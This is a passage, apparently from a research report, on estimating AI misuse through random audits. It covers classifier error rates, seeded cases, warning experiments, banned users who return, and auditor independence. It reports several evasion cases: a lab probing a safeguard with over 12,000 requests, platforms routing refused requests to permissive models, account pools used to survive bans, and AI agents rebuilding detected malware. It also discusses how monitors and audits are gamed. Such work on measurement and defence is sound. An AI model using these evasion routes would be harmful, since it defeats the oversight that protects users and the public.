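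A weak reviewer makes the denominator small. With a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 99.9%, it is about 0.1, so any error in the numerator grows tenfold. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in such cases. If the reviewer flags nothing at all, no correction can recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the faults in AI agents that handle transactions and, in one set of cases, flagged none.

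Analysts often replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, does so whenever the observed rate is below the classifier's false-alarm rate of 3.2%. That rate comes from three errors in 94 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. Such a zero means only that the rate was too low to measure, and a provider shouldn't present it as evidence of no misuse.

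The published range should include both the sampling error and the uncertainty about the reviewer's error rates. This can change the conclusion. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced an apparent difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points. With both kinds of uncertainty included, the range ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the data did not show which condition had the higher rate.

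### Error rates of current misuse classifiers

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity for signs that it is helping with an attack on computer systems. With the same settings throughout, the classifier flagged very different shares of harmless material:

| Material | Share flagged |
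|---|---|
| Harmful segments of test conversations | 93.1% |
| Harmless test conversations | 5.44% |
| Harmless coding sessions from a separate collection | 0.56% |

The false-alarm rate was almost ten times as high for one kind of harmless use as for the other. A provider can't use a specificity from a published test in the Rogan-Gladen formula, because specificity depends on what the provider's own users do. It needs to measure the error rates on a random part of its own audit sample, as Pinterest does.

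An audit's sensitivity would probably be lower than 93.1%. An AI system labelled the test material and left out segments it couldn't label clearly, so the hardest cases are missing. The classifier also performed worse on material from real deployments than on synthetic conversations.

General-purpose AI models, which read each coding session as a whole, raised fewer false alarms on them. One model flagged none of the 3,217 sessions, but the researchers calculated that its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12%. That is 120 per 100,000, or 24 times the rate of misuse in the earlier example.

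Test results can also mislead because misuse is common in benchmarks but rare in the real world, as Pramod and colleagues point out. They report how many harmful cases a monitor catches when it may flag up to 10% of the harmless ones. Flagging 10% of 50 million accounts would produce about five million false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that its tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

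The best figure from real use comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports that a new system for blocking dangerous requests refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of traffic. The earlier system had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Even 0.05% is high for an audit of accounts. If mistakes are independent, an account that sends 100 harmless queries has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, so about 2.4 million of 50 million such accounts would be wrongly flagged at least once.

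With error rates like these, people need to read every sampled account that the AI reviewer flags. If the reviewer flags 0.56% of the 100,000 low-risk accounts, people have to read 560 accounts, which takes about 280 hours. A small increase in the false-alarm rate can add a lot of work. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter whose false-alarm rate turns out to be 1.5% instead of 1%, so analysts have to read 750 harmless emails a day instead of 500.

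Staff also make mistakes, and each mistake in the low-risk group counts 500 times in the estimate. If staff wrongly confirmed 1% of the 560 flagged accounts, those five or six mistakes would add about 2,800 false violators, more than the whole estimate of 2,500. At least one other person should therefore judge every confirmed case in this group without knowing the first verdict.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

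Staff who read only flagged accounts never see the violators that the AI reviewer passed. Reading a random sample of the other accounts would help little when violations are rare. If staff read 2,000 of the low-risk accounts that the AI reviewer had passed and found no violations, there could still be up to 75,000 violators among the 50 million. The provider therefore needs other ways to estimate *d*, the chance that a reviewer recognises a violation. The methods below come from tax and other fields, and using them to audit AI accounts would be new.

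One way to estimate how much misuse reviewers miss is to compare them with each other, as the IRS does in detection controlled estimation. An AI provider could make a fairer comparison than the IRS can, because it can easily assign cases to reviewers at random. If each reviewer checks 200 high-risk accounts, the provider can clearly distinguish one who finds violations in 20% of them from one who finds violations in 10%. The comparison doesn't work in the low-risk group, where no reviewer finds enough violators, and it can't reveal misuse that even the best reviewer misses.

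The provider can also mix seeded violations into the real cases. If reviewers find 80 out of 100, the estimate of *d* is 80%, with a range of about 71% to 87%. The upper limit for the low-risk group then rises from 1,500 to about 1,900 violators. Adding more seeded cases is an easy way to narrow the range, but the estimate applies only to violations that resemble them. Cases copied from past bans are probably too easy to find, because someone has already detected them. Cases that staff invent may lack the months of ordinary activity in a real account. If reviewers recognise real violations only half as often as seeded ones, *d* is 40% and the limit is 3,750.

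Another approach is to have two reviewers examine the same accounts independently. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Suppose reviewer A finds 40 violators and reviewer B finds 30, with 20 in common. B found 20 of A's 40, which suggests that B finds half of all violators. B's 30 should then be half of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

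The reviewers found 50 different violators between them, so they probably missed about 10. With such small numbers, the range for the total is roughly 50 to 70.

This estimate depends on the reviewers making mistakes independently. Suppose there are actually 100 violators, but 40 disguise their activity too well for either reviewer to recognise it. Of the other 60, the first reviewer would still find 40 and the second 30, with 20 in common, so the estimate would still be 60. If the same cases tend to be hard for both reviewers, the estimate will be too low. Two AI reviewers built on similar models would probably miss many of the same violators.

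The estimate can also be too high if A specialises in fraud and B in hacking, because they will find few of the same violators. False alarms inflate it too. If 10 of the 40 that A flagged were innocent and B correctly cleared them, the true total would be about 30 × 30 / 20 = 45.

The most serious weakness of all these methods is that they will overestimate *d* if some misuse looks innocent to every reviewer and nobody thinks to include anything like it among the seeded cases. Agreement between the methods would therefore be little reassurance. The best check is outside evidence, such as accounts that the police have linked to a crime, although there may be very little of it.

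### When the log does not reveal the purpose

Reviewers may know exactly what a user did and still not know whether it was misuse. Alfano and colleagues, for example, treat scanning a network or testing its defences as harmful only if the purpose is malicious.

Reading the whole account helps auditors judge a user's intent. OpenAI says that in its tests on self-harm and violence, harmful intent typically isn't clear from any single message but can become clear from the wider conversation. An account is also easier to judge if it contains stolen passwords or a ransom note. But many accounts contain no such clues, and careful wrongdoers have good reason to avoid leaving them.

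A tax auditor can ask for bank statements and receipts, and a taxpayer who can't support a deduction will usually lose it. An AI provider can ask a user for proof of permission to test a network, but it can't compel an answer. If it counted everyone who didn't provide proof as a violator, its estimate of misuse would include many honest users who ignored the request.

The provider should therefore let reviewers record that they can't tell whether an account is a violator, and publish a range. Suppose reviewers find 400 clear violators in the high-risk sample and 300 accounts that they can't judge. The group then contains 2,000 violators if none of the unclear accounts are violators and 3,500 if all of them are. That range of 1,500 is as wide as the low-risk group's, and a larger sample wouldn't narrow it.

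Asking some of these users to prove that they had permission might lower the upper figure. If the provider wrote to a random 100 of the 300, and 60 proved it, about 180 of the 300 would be innocent. The upper figure would then fall from 3,500 to about 2,600, ignoring sampling error and forged documents. Tax auditors can also ask for proof, but they have more power to compel it. Users who received the letters would also learn that somebody was examining their accounts.

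Alternatively, the provider could write a rule that doesn't depend on the user's purpose, such as a ban on producing working code to break into a named system. Reviewers could apply this rule much more consistently, but it would also count requests from authorised security testers. The audit would therefore measure how often the model supplied something dangerous, not how often people misused it.

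### Which kinds of misuse an audit could estimate

An audit works best for misuse that is common and recognisable from the log. The frequencies below are informed guesses, except that the Grok samples show how common sexualised images can be on one service:

| Kind of misuse | Likely frequency | Recognisable from the log? | What about 150,000 audits could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of real people | Common on a permissive service | Often | A fairly precise rate |
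| Bulk spam and fake reviews | Fairly common | Often | A usable rate |
| Scams and phishing | Uncommon | Often unclear | A wide range |
| Breaking into computer systems | Rare | Depends on permission | A minimum and a loose upper limit |
| Work on biological weapons | Extremely rare | Sometimes, by specialists | An upper limit only |

A good classifier can move a kind of misuse up this list by putting most violators in a small high-risk group. This narrows the range for the violators it flags, but not for those it scores as harmless.

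Random audits are a poor use of reviewers' time for the rarest and most dangerous misuse. If ten accounts among 50 million were seeking help with a biological weapon, a provider would have to audit about 15 million to have a 95% chance of including even one. An upper limit of 1,500 such accounts would not help it decide whether the danger was serious. The provider would learn more by putting realistic seeded cases through its ordinary monitoring, because it can measure how often the monitoring catches them without knowing how many real cases exist.

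## Users who adapt, and what an announcement experiment could show

An audit that works once may not work a second time, because users can learn about it and change what they do. Suppose a provider audits a random sample of accounts and finds misuse in 0.50% of them. It then warns all its users that it may review their activity, audits a new sample and finds misuse in 0.30%. If reviewers recognised 60% of violators both times, true misuse fell from 0.83% to 0.50%. If misuse did not change at all, reviewers recognised only 36% of violators after the warning. Other combinations fit the same two results:

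| True misuse after the warning | Share of violators recognised | Change in misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50% | 60% | Down 40% |
| 0.67% | 45% | Down 20% |
| 0.83% | 36% | None |
| 1.00% | 30% | Up 20% |

The case in the last row could happen if users who find a disguise that works become bolder. A larger sample would measure the 0.30% more precisely, but it would not help us tell which row is correct.

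### Warning some users and not others

Something besides the warning may have changed between the two audits, such as the classifier or the popularity of a particular scam. The provider can control for this by warning only some users, as Denmark's tax agency did with its letters. It could draw 100,000 accounts at random, tell half of them that staff may review their activity over the next three months, and tell the others nothing. Reviewers would examine both groups' activity from those months in the same depth, without knowing who had received the message.

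If they found 250 violators among the unwarned accounts and 150 among the warned ones, the warning would have cut the observed rate by 0.20 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 0.12 to 0.28. About 16,000 accounts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall this large. For rarer misuse, the groups needed quickly become impractically large. To detect a fall from 5 to 3 violators per 100,000 accounts, the provider would need about 1.6 million accounts in each group.

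As in the tax experiments, some people may respond to any official message. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025), a review of experiments on online platforms, reports that reminding suspended Facebook users of the rules increased their adherence. It also cites a caution that reminders may work only if they state the consequences clearly. The provider should therefore send a third group a reminder of the rules that doesn't mention reviews. Comparing that group with the warned group would better estimate the effect of expecting a review.

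Random assignment establishes that the warning caused the fall in what reviewers found, but not whether violators stopped, left or hid their misuse better.

The provider can learn more by going back to the logs from before the warning, when neither group had any new reason to hide. It should read them only after the experiment ends, since it would have to ban any violators it found earlier. Suppose these older logs reveal 250 violators in each group, and the provider checks what they did next:

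| What the earlier violators did | Unwarned group | Warned group |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the account | 25 | 60 |
| Still visibly broke the rule | 125 | 65 |
| Stayed and appeared clean | 100 | 125 |

The warning reduced the number of visible violators by 60. Of these, 35 left and 25 stayed but appeared clean, so departures accounted for more than half of the apparent improvement. The provider would still not know whether the 25 had reformed or hidden their misuse, or what the 35 did after leaving.

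### Telling deterrence from hiding

Other measurements could help, because stopping, hiding and leaving should affect them differently:

| | If violators stop | If they hide better | If they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations that reviewers find | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Account closures | Little change | Little change | More |
| Lawful use by earlier violators | Little change | Little change | Less |
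| Harm seen outside the service | Less | Little change | Little change |
| Share of up-to-date seeded cases found | Same | Lower | Same |

Account closures are easy to count, but they indicate departures only if people don't then open new accounts. Honest users may also leave because they dislike the idea of anyone reading their conversations. The provider would have to check the closed accounts' old logs to see how many belonged to violators.

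Lawful use is informative only if violators also use the service for ordinary tasks, and an account opened purely to run a scam has no lawful use that could decline. Measuring lawful use on a large scale is feasible. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, which each tracked how often 100,000 users visited, what they read and what they posted. An AI provider could use the same kind of data to check whether a warning discourages honest people from using its service, which would be a drawback even if the warning also deterred misuse.

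Seeded cases can show whether reviewers have become worse at recognising violations. Suppose staff build 200 cases around the disguises that users adopted after the warning, and reviewers find 90 of them, or 45%. The true rate in the warned group would then be about 0.67%, with uncertainty about detection alone giving a range of 0.58% to 0.79%. Misuse would have fallen by about 20%, not the 40% suggested by the observed rates. But staff learn about new disguises mainly from users they catch, so the seeded cases will probably be too easy to recognise and the provider will tend to overestimate deterrence.

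Evidence from outside the service is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on what reviewers notice. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes an experiment that collected such evidence in Chile, which bans the sale of hake, a threatened fish, each September while it breeds. The government sent inspectors to randomly chosen markets, and the researchers sent mystery shoppers, trained surveyors who posed as customers and tried to buy hake. Inspections reduced illegal sales but didn't end them. Many vendors took the fish off display but still sold it to customers who asked, so the shoppers could detect sales that an inspector might have missed.

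Most AI misuse has no customers a surveyor could pose as, and fraud victims usually can't tell whether AI was involved. The provider could instead warn everyone in some countries and nobody in others, then compare fraud reports. This would work only if its service contributed to a large share of fraud. If it contributed to 2% of fraud, even a 40% fall in misuse would reduce reports by 0.8%, which ordinary fluctuations would hide.

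The Chilean study also suggests that an experiment can end too soon. In its model, a vendor compares two ways of selling:

average gain from selling openly = *v* − *Ω* × *θ*

average gain from selling secretly = *v* − *Ω* × *θ* × (1 − *g*) − *c*

Here *v* is the profit, *Ω* the fine, *θ* the chance of an inspection, *c* the cost of hiding the fish, and *g* the chance that hiding the fish avoids a fine during an inspection. The vendor learns from each inspection where inspectors don't look, so *g* rises. Suppose the profit is $100, the fine $300, the chance of inspection 40% and the cost of hiding $20. Selling openly loses $20 on average. If *g* is 10%, selling secretly loses $28 on average, so the vendor stops selling. Once *g* reaches 50%, selling secretly gains $20 on average and the vendor starts again, although inspections are as frequent as before.

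The results fit this account. Inspections on a predictable schedule became less effective over time, and frequent inspections worked less well than infrequent ones. AI users can similarly learn from refusals and bans. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would get past a safeguard, then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. A provider that measured the effect of a warning only in the first three months could mistake a temporary fall in misuse for a lasting one, so it should audit both groups again later.

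### What warnings have done on other platforms

The closest real tests are of warnings shown to people who search for child sexual abuse material. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. Pornhub showed a warning and a chatbot to 2.8 million British users who had made such searches, and 82% did not search for the material again in that session. Some would have stopped anyway, and others may have tried again the next day or on another site.

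Experiments that used a fake website are better evidence because they had control groups. People who saw a warning that mentioned tracing or the police were significantly more likely to turn back. Messages offering confidential therapy worked about as well, so fear of detection may not be the only reason warnings work.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues ran their own experiment on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web, where the Tor network conceals who users are. Over 140 days, more than 3 million of almost 20 million searches contained a banned term and triggered a warning. In the second half, the site rotated through nine messages, some about the risk of arrest and others about harm to children or how to get help. The click-through rate to help resources rose from 8.73% to 15.67%, but the rate of banned searches did not detectably change. The new messages replaced an older warning, so the experiment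 compared wordings and can't show whether having a warning reduces banned searches.

A message about arrest is also less credible on Tor, where the police can't easily trace users. A warning of review would be similarly unconvincing to someone who runs an AI model on their own computer. In this experiment, the messages about harm to children had the largest effect.

Ahmia's longer record is ambiguous in the same way as the fall from 0.50% to 0.30%. Between 2017 and 2024, searches for abuse material fell by 57.7% while total searches doubled, and the researchers attribute the fall to the site's blocking and warnings. But during the experiment, Ahmia used a list of 1,281 terms to identify such searches. If it counted the earlier ones in a similar way, people who switched to words not on the list or to another search engine would also have dropped out of the count.

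How people respond may depend on how serious the violation is. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) examined what Reddit users did after moderators removed their posts. For the most serious violations, moderation could reduce participation but did not lead users to follow the rules. If AI users behave similarly, a warning about serious misuse would cause more of them to leave than to reform.

### Users who talk and people with many accounts

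Unwarned users may hear about the warning and become more careful too, as may have happened in Minnesota through press coverage, so the experiment could underestimate the warning's effect. Users discuss such messages online. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (2025), a study of a chat service with avatars, cites evidence that seeing a friend lose an account can discourage a user from breaking the rules.

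People with several accounts are a bigger problem. Suppose an operator has ten accounts and the provider warns half of all accounts at random. For any of the ten that is in the unwarned group, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the other nine was warned. An operator who then became careful everywhere would reduce misuse in both groups, and the experiment would show almost no effect. If the provider warned only 1% of accounts, the chance would fall to about 9%. Even 1% may be too many for the largest operators. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, and with that many accounts the chance would be about 25%.

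An operator could also move misuse from warned accounts to unwarned ones, which would make the warning look more effective than it was. If each group had 250 violators and 50 of those in the warned group did this, reviewers would find 200 violators there and 300 in the unwarned group. Warned accounts would appear to have a third less misuse, although the total had not changed.

The provider can reduce both errors by linking accounts that share a payment card, device or employer, then warning all or none of each linked group. It could also warn 1% of accounts in some countries and 50% in others. If unwarned users behaved better in the countries where more accounts were warned, the difference would be an estimate of how far the warning had spread, provided that users mostly talk to people in their own country.

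Neither approach works for operators who keep their accounts separate, or for accounts they open after the experiment starts, which belong to neither group. Sometimes many people are behind one account. Anthropic found a reseller using a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. A warning sent to that account would have reached the reseller, who had little reason to pass it on.

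### Banned users who return or move

A taxpayer can rarely leave the tax system. An AI user can move to another provider or to an open-weight model, whose files are public, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it without a provider watching. Other differences also make the tax experiments an uncertain guide:

| | Taxpayer | AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Usually one tax number, which employers and banks also use | Often only an email address and a payment card |
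| Repeated contact | A return every year | None once the user leaves |
| Penalty | The unpaid tax, a fine and sometimes prosecution | Usually the loss of the account |
| Exit | Emigrate or work off the books | Switch to another model |

A scammer who earns $1,000 a month through an account that costs $30 to replace will carry on even if the provider bans every account within a month. But this scammer also has little reason to pay for a good disguise, so where accounts are cheap, a good deal of misuse may be crude and easy to detect. A company that has built its product on one provider's model has far more to lose from a ban, so a warning is much more likely to influence it.

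Several of Anthropic's cases from 2026 involve people who returned after a ban. In May it banned the operator of a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude. One researcher had sought help with a grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous. The operator regained access within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The platform's customers also kept reaching Claude through partner companies whose arrangements leave no stored record of the content, so an audit of stored logs could not have sampled that use.

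Organisations can prepare for bans in advance. Anthropic says Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to train its own models on Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to a second one.

Others moved between services. The banned platform's operator modified it so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab, gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model, because they thought the safeguards on those were weaker. Anthropic discovered a political influence campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform.

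A ban may also come too late to matter. A consultant used Claude to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant stopped the design work but not the surveillance.

These cases don't show how many banned users return or move to another service, since they leave out people who gave up and people who came back without Anthropic noticing. To measure movement between services, a provider would need data from its competitors. Nobody has the logs for open-weight models, so only evidence of real-world harm would help there.

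Moving misuse to a less capable model can still reduce harm. Anthropic's classifiers blocked high-risk work on its stronger models, so a researcher planning experiments on bird flu used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these gave much less help than its more capable models would have. An experiment that counted only violations would miss this benefit.

Anthropic can now require users to prove their identity if their accounts show signs of abuse. This makes it harder for violators to return and would also help an experimenter link their accounts. But because signs of abuse trigger the checks, the experimenter could link careless violators' accounts more reliably than those of well-hidden violators.

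### When more monitoring only adds work

If banned users keep coming back with new methods, a provider can catch more of them without reducing harm. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), analyses this problem for a regulator and a single firm. The regulator commits to a detection technology. The firm decides whether to do something harmful and, if the regulator catches and punishes it, whether to pay for a redesign that the regulator must learn to detect from scratch.

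The model has three possible outcomes: the firm complies from the start, causes harm until the regulator recognises it, or keeps redesigning. A simplified example illustrates them. Suppose a firm earns $1,000 a week from a harmful practice, pays a $1,000 fine each time the regulator recognises it, and can redesign it for $2,000. A redesign then pays only if the new version survives for more than three weeks:

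| Time the regulator takes to recognise a version | What the firm does | Cases caught in a year | Weeks of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | Keeps redesigning | About 5 | 52 |
| 5 weeks | Keeps redesigning | About 10 | 52 |
| 2 weeks | Stops when caught | 1 | 2 |
| Half a week | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

Going from ten weeks to five doubles the regulator's caseload and prevents no harm. The investment pays off only if it brings the time below three weeks. If AI cuts the cost of a redesign to $500, the threshold drops to a week and a half, so two weeks is no longer fast enough. Jin and colleagues also find in their model that the regulator needs to invest more if the firm can use AI too.

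They add that false alarms matter as much as detection when people have to review what AI flags. Suppose reviewers can read 500 cases a day, and a classifier flags 50 real violations and 400 innocent cases each day. The reviewers can read all 450 and find all 50 violations. A more sensitive classifier flags 60 real violations and 900 innocent cases. If the reviewers read 500 of these 960 cases at random, they find only about 31 violations.

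Some of this applies to AI users. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a companion article, argues that the same cycle of detection and redesign occurs in phishing, robocalls and investment scams. AI has already made some redesigns easier. Anthropic's report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it. The model's assumption of limited penalties also fits AI users well, since a provider can usually do no more than close an account.

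The threshold carries over less well, because a provider has millions of users with different costs. Slightly better monitoring might discourage a casual user who wouldn't bother to redesign anything, even if it had no effect on a professional. Across a whole service, harm would probably fall gradually as monitoring improved, and the prediction that small investments achieve nothing is too pessimistic.

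Jin and colleagues' model may be too optimistic about determined users. The regulated firm in the model can comply, stop or redesign, but it can't move to another regulator. An AI user may not need to redesign anything if the same request will work from a new account or with another provider. A provider could cross the threshold and see misuse on its service collapse when the misuse has only moved elsewhere. The paper is also purely theoretical. To test its model on AI users, a provider would have to vary its monitoring at random and compare both the number of bans and the harm outside the service.

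### Secret and announced audits

A secret audit measures how people behave under the monitoring they already expect, while an announced audit measures how they behave when they also expect the audit. The secret audit is better for a first estimate of misuse because users have not adapted to it and the provider's existing evidence on detection is more likely to apply. But it deters nobody and can't show how users would respond to a warning. A provider that wants both results should run the secret audit first, because users who had seen an announcement would still know about it during a later secret audit.

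An announcement can also reveal enough for users to evade the audits. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that regularly reports a figure on its AI system to an auditor. If the company knows which reports the auditor will check, it can be honest in those and exaggerate in the rest, and the audits will find nothing wrong. If it knows only how often audits happen, and the auditor picks the dates at random and keeps them secret, it risks being caught when it exaggerates. An AI provider could similarly announce that it reviews random accounts without saying which ones or when.

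Random audits may deter misuse even when their main purpose is measurement. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Dynamic Monitoring*, show in a theoretical model that an inspector who values the data from inspections stays vigilant, which lowers the rate of violations. If this applies to AI, a provider that audits every year will be measuring misuse that its own audits may have already reduced. The figure would help the provider manage the service, but it would probably understate how much misuse there would be without the audits.

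Publishing the results is another kind of announcement. If a provider reported that its reviewers found 80% of seeded spam but only 20% of seeded scams, scammers would learn that they were unlikely to be caught. Overall rates reveal less, but a low one could still make violators more confident or lead honest users to worry less about scams. The provider couldn't easily measure these effects, because anyone could read the report, which would leave no unaware group of users for comparison.

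As a compromise, the provider could publish the overall rate promptly and withhold the detection figures until it has replaced the classifier they describe, but outsiders could not check the estimate until then.

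## Who could run such a programme, and whether its figures could be trusted

A provider that publishes a misuse rate but withholds its detection figures is asking outsiders to trust it, and they have some reason not to. Unlike a tax agency, which uses legal powers to measure what other people do, a provider would be measuring its own customers, and the result would reflect on how well it polices them.

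Competition makes this worse, because a provider with better reviewers can appear to have more misuse, while a provider that publishes nothing avoids the comparison. Suppose that 0.5% of accounts at each of two providers break the same rule, but one provider's reviewers recognise 60% of the violators they see and the other's recognise 20%. If both publish what their reviewers found, the first reports 0.3% and the second 0.1%, so the first appears to have three times as much misuse.

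### Tax agencies have a stake too

The IRS had planned to publish its tax gap estimate for 2023 in autumn 2025. It had not published it by November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The article reports that the economist Paul Krugman said there was no sign of when, if ever, the figure would come out.

Frank Bisignano, the agency's chief executive, has questioned before Congress whether the estimates are useful. He wants to know how much of the gap is "addressable", which Johnson takes to mean the part the IRS can tackle without new legislation. That is a sensible question for a manager, but the addressable gap would be a poor replacement for the tax gap. An agency with fewer auditors can pursue less of the missing tax, so the addressable gap might shrink after staff cuts even if people were evading more.

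Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, cites a *New York Times* report that the Trump administration delayed the estimate, and suspects that the administration wants to hide falling tax collections. The evidence for that motive is weak, because a figure for 2023 can't show the effect of staff cuts that began in 2025. But the figure would have been the baseline for judging those cuts, so the delay, whatever the reason for it, makes an unflattering comparison harder.

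An agency can also benefit from a large gap. People who want a bigger IRS budget have cited the estimates, and in 2021 Charles Rettig, then the commissioner, speculated that the gap could be as much as $1 trillion a year. The agency's later projection for 2022 was $696 billion. A provider's safety team might prefer a high misuse figure when asking for more staff, though the company as a whole would presumably prefer to publish a low one.

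*Actions Are Needed to Improve the Completeness, Development, and Review* (2023), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), says that the IRS had no written procedures for producing its estimates. Staff relied on experience and on computer programs whose explanatory notes varied from one analyst to the next. Managers reviewed the estimates but kept no record of the reviews. A panel of outside experts had last met in 2015 and did not review the next two sets of estimates, because the IRS consulted it only about "major" changes and decided for itself which changes were major. TIGTA was concerned that errors could go unnoticed, but did not report finding any.

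TIGTA also learned that the divisions that carry out the audits decide which kinds of taxpayer to leave out. The researchers can therefore measure only what other parts of the agency choose to examine. An AI provider's researchers would face much the same limit if product teams decided which conversations to log.

The IRS accepted five of TIGTA's six recommendations. It declined to write one consolidated set of procedures, but agreed to put the existing documents and code in one folder. It also promised to have an advisory panel review the next major change in method, which it expected in 2025, and to publish a summary of the panel's views with the estimates. The missing update may therefore also be delaying the first public account of that review. An AI provider could reduce this risk by committing to a publication date before it draws the sample.

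### A provider on its own

The best argument for leaving the audit to the provider is that it already holds the logs, so it could start at once and no other organisation would have to see anybody's conversations. But the provider would also choose the rule and the accounts to include, and decide whether to publish the result.

Researchers already complain that outsiders cannot check the reports companies publish on ordinary AI use. *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (Guo) quotes Anka Reuel of Stanford as saying, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." AI companies also scored an average of only 40 out of 100 on a transparency index from researchers at Stanford (2025) and other institutions, well below the previous year's score. The index covers many subjects, including training data and environmental impact, so it is only indirect evidence about whether their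 misuse figures could be trusted.

Reuel and her colleagues have built an alternative, the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing collections of real conversations that people agreed to share. It contains 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models. The combined data showed differences between models, and even within a single model, that companies' own reports tended to miss.

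This collection of donated conversations is useful for studying ordinary use, but it can't replace a provider's logs for estimating misuse. People running scams are unlikely to donate their conversations to researchers. The collection is also too small. If five users in 100,000 were violators, and they shared their conversations as readily as everyone else, a sample of 5,000 users would include an average of 0.25 violators.

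### Letting outsiders in

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of how people use Claude: a lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot, which the company believes is the first of its kind. Each group received aggregate findings from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May, but nobody outside Anthropic saw the conversations.

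The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation. A tool called Anthropic Insights then sorted the answers into categories and produced a description and a count for each. Anthropic could review the results only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules. The researchers were otherwise free to publish their findings, including any that embarrassed the company.

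The three groups therefore had real freedom to choose their questions. But none set out to measure misuse, and the same arrangement would be poorly suited to measuring it. The sample left out every Team, Enterprise and API customer (API customers connect their own software to the model), according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), so it couldn't have included criminals who use a company's stolen API key. METR's sample was narrower still, because it contained only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

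Rare misuse would also disappear from the results, because the tool protects privacy by dropping any category with too few users or conversations. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular kind of fraud. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 such conversations, so the tool would drop the category and the researchers would never learn that it existed. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which would protect users better but hide more misuse.

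Outsiders also can't check Claude's answers against the conversations. Anthropic warns that Claude will name a problem even where nothing went wrong if a question requires one for every conversation, and that its descriptions sometimes overstate safety issues. The groups could test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to Anthropic's own traffic. Without access to that traffic, outsiders couldn't measure the error rates they would need to correct an estimate of rare misuse.

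Finally, Anthropic redacted or removed categories that covered about 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study. It withheld categories describing misuse only if they revealed how users had got around the safeguards, and it told the researchers what it had changed and why. These gaps hardly matter for a study of how people collaborate with AI. But if the true misuse rate were five in 100,000, the withheld share of conversations would be hundreds of times larger than the share involving misuse.

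An auditor with deeper access could avoid most of these problems. Anthropic is already giving a METR team "employee-like access" to evaluate the safety of its systems, though that work doesn't cover users' violations. An auditor with similar access could draw the random sample, add seeded cases without telling the reviewers, and reread some of the accounts.

The auditor could also open its own accounts to test whether the provider's list of accounts is complete. If it signed up for 60 accounts in different ways and found all of them on the list, it could be fairly confident that the list omitted no more than about 5% of such accounts. This test would not have exposed the unmonitored contractor platforms that Anthropic discovered in 2026, because ordinary customers can't sign up for them.

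The weak point of this option is that the auditor depends on the provider. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, and it paid for the analysis. That was reasonable in a pilot, but in a permanent programme an auditor that wanted its access renewed would have a reason to be lenient. The work is also slow and expensive, which Anthropic says will make the pilot hard to expand.

### Companies that learn how the auditor works

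An honest and independent auditor can still lose to a company that adapts. The company that Burnat and Davidson simulated reports to its auditor over 12 rounds, and a higher figure makes it look better. The auditor allows for sampling error, so it objects only if the reported figure differs from the true one by more than:

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share the company reports and *n* is the number of cases behind it. If *p* is close to 50%, the allowance is about 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. A company that exaggerates by five points can therefore escape by basing its report on fewer cases. The researchers tried several kinds of auditor against several kinds of company:

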